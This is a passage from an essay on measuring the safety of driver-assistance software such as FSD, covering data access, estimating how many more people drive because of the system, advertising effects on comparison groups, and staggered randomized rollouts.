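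Access to data is as important as the choice of figures. The maker of FSD holds nearly all of the data on it. Outside groups can assess a system better when the company's mileage is available. In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers, but said that wider deployment requires a better system for tracking safety. Even that result is a rate, so it would fill in only part of the table.

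### Can anyone attribute the behavior to the product?

A maker might object that drivers decide for themselves when to drive, so an evaluator shouldn't count their decisions as an effect of the product. For a single driver, there is often too little evidence to show that the product changed the decision. Nobody can prove that a particular nurse would have slept at the hospital if her car hadn't had FSD.

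The report can count the people who drove because of the system without identifying any of them. If 700 people drive in towns with the system and 200 drive in otherwise similar towns without it, the system led 500 more people to drive. Similarly, drug trials can show that a drug prevents heart attacks without showing which patients would have had one.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who use it, and that good results for individual components don't establish it. In one of their examples, Boeing cited a subsystem's record in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the new 737 MAX airliner, but the airliner's version had important differences that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed. They also describe how the car industry dismissed crashes as human recklessness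 before Ralph Nader challenged that view in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*.

Advertising raises a harder version of the objection. If a company promotes FSD nationally, people in the towns still waiting for it will see the same videos. Some may start to trust the assistance they already have, which would add crashes to the comparison group and make FSD look safer than it is. A trial of the software therefore doesn't measure the effect of the company's publicity. Regional advertising would help, but Elon Musk's posts on X would still reach both groups. An evaluator can only say that the estimate leaves this effect out.

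### Would full accounting delay useful systems?

The monitored version prevents one crash a night for every 1,000 tired workers, so each night a regulator delays it to wait for better data results in one more crash. Delaying the unmonitored version prevents 0.8 crashes a night. Until someone has measured behavior, the regulator may not know which kind of product is under review.

A staggered release avoids most of this dilemma because people start using the system while researchers measure its effects. If a maker needs a year to reach every region anyway, choosing the order at random doesn't lengthen the average wait. Software updates can reach everyone overnight, so staggering them would cause a real delay, but it could be short. A maker could release the feature to a random tenth of owners for two months, count their late-night drives, and continue the rollout if the increase was well below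 the break-even point. Crash totals would come later, during the rollout.

Two months wouldn't be long enough to catch every effect. Drivers may take years to lose their skills, and chatbot users may take months to lose touch with friends. The maker would have to keep a small comparison group for longer, or accept that the early report covers only early effects. Withholding the system from a tenth of owners for two years would deprive them of a real benefit if the system turns out to be good, but withholding it from everyone would be much worse.

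Ordinary crash comparisons are enough for products such as emergency braking. The full report is worth the effort for products that give people a new reason to take a risk, as FSD does for tired drivers.
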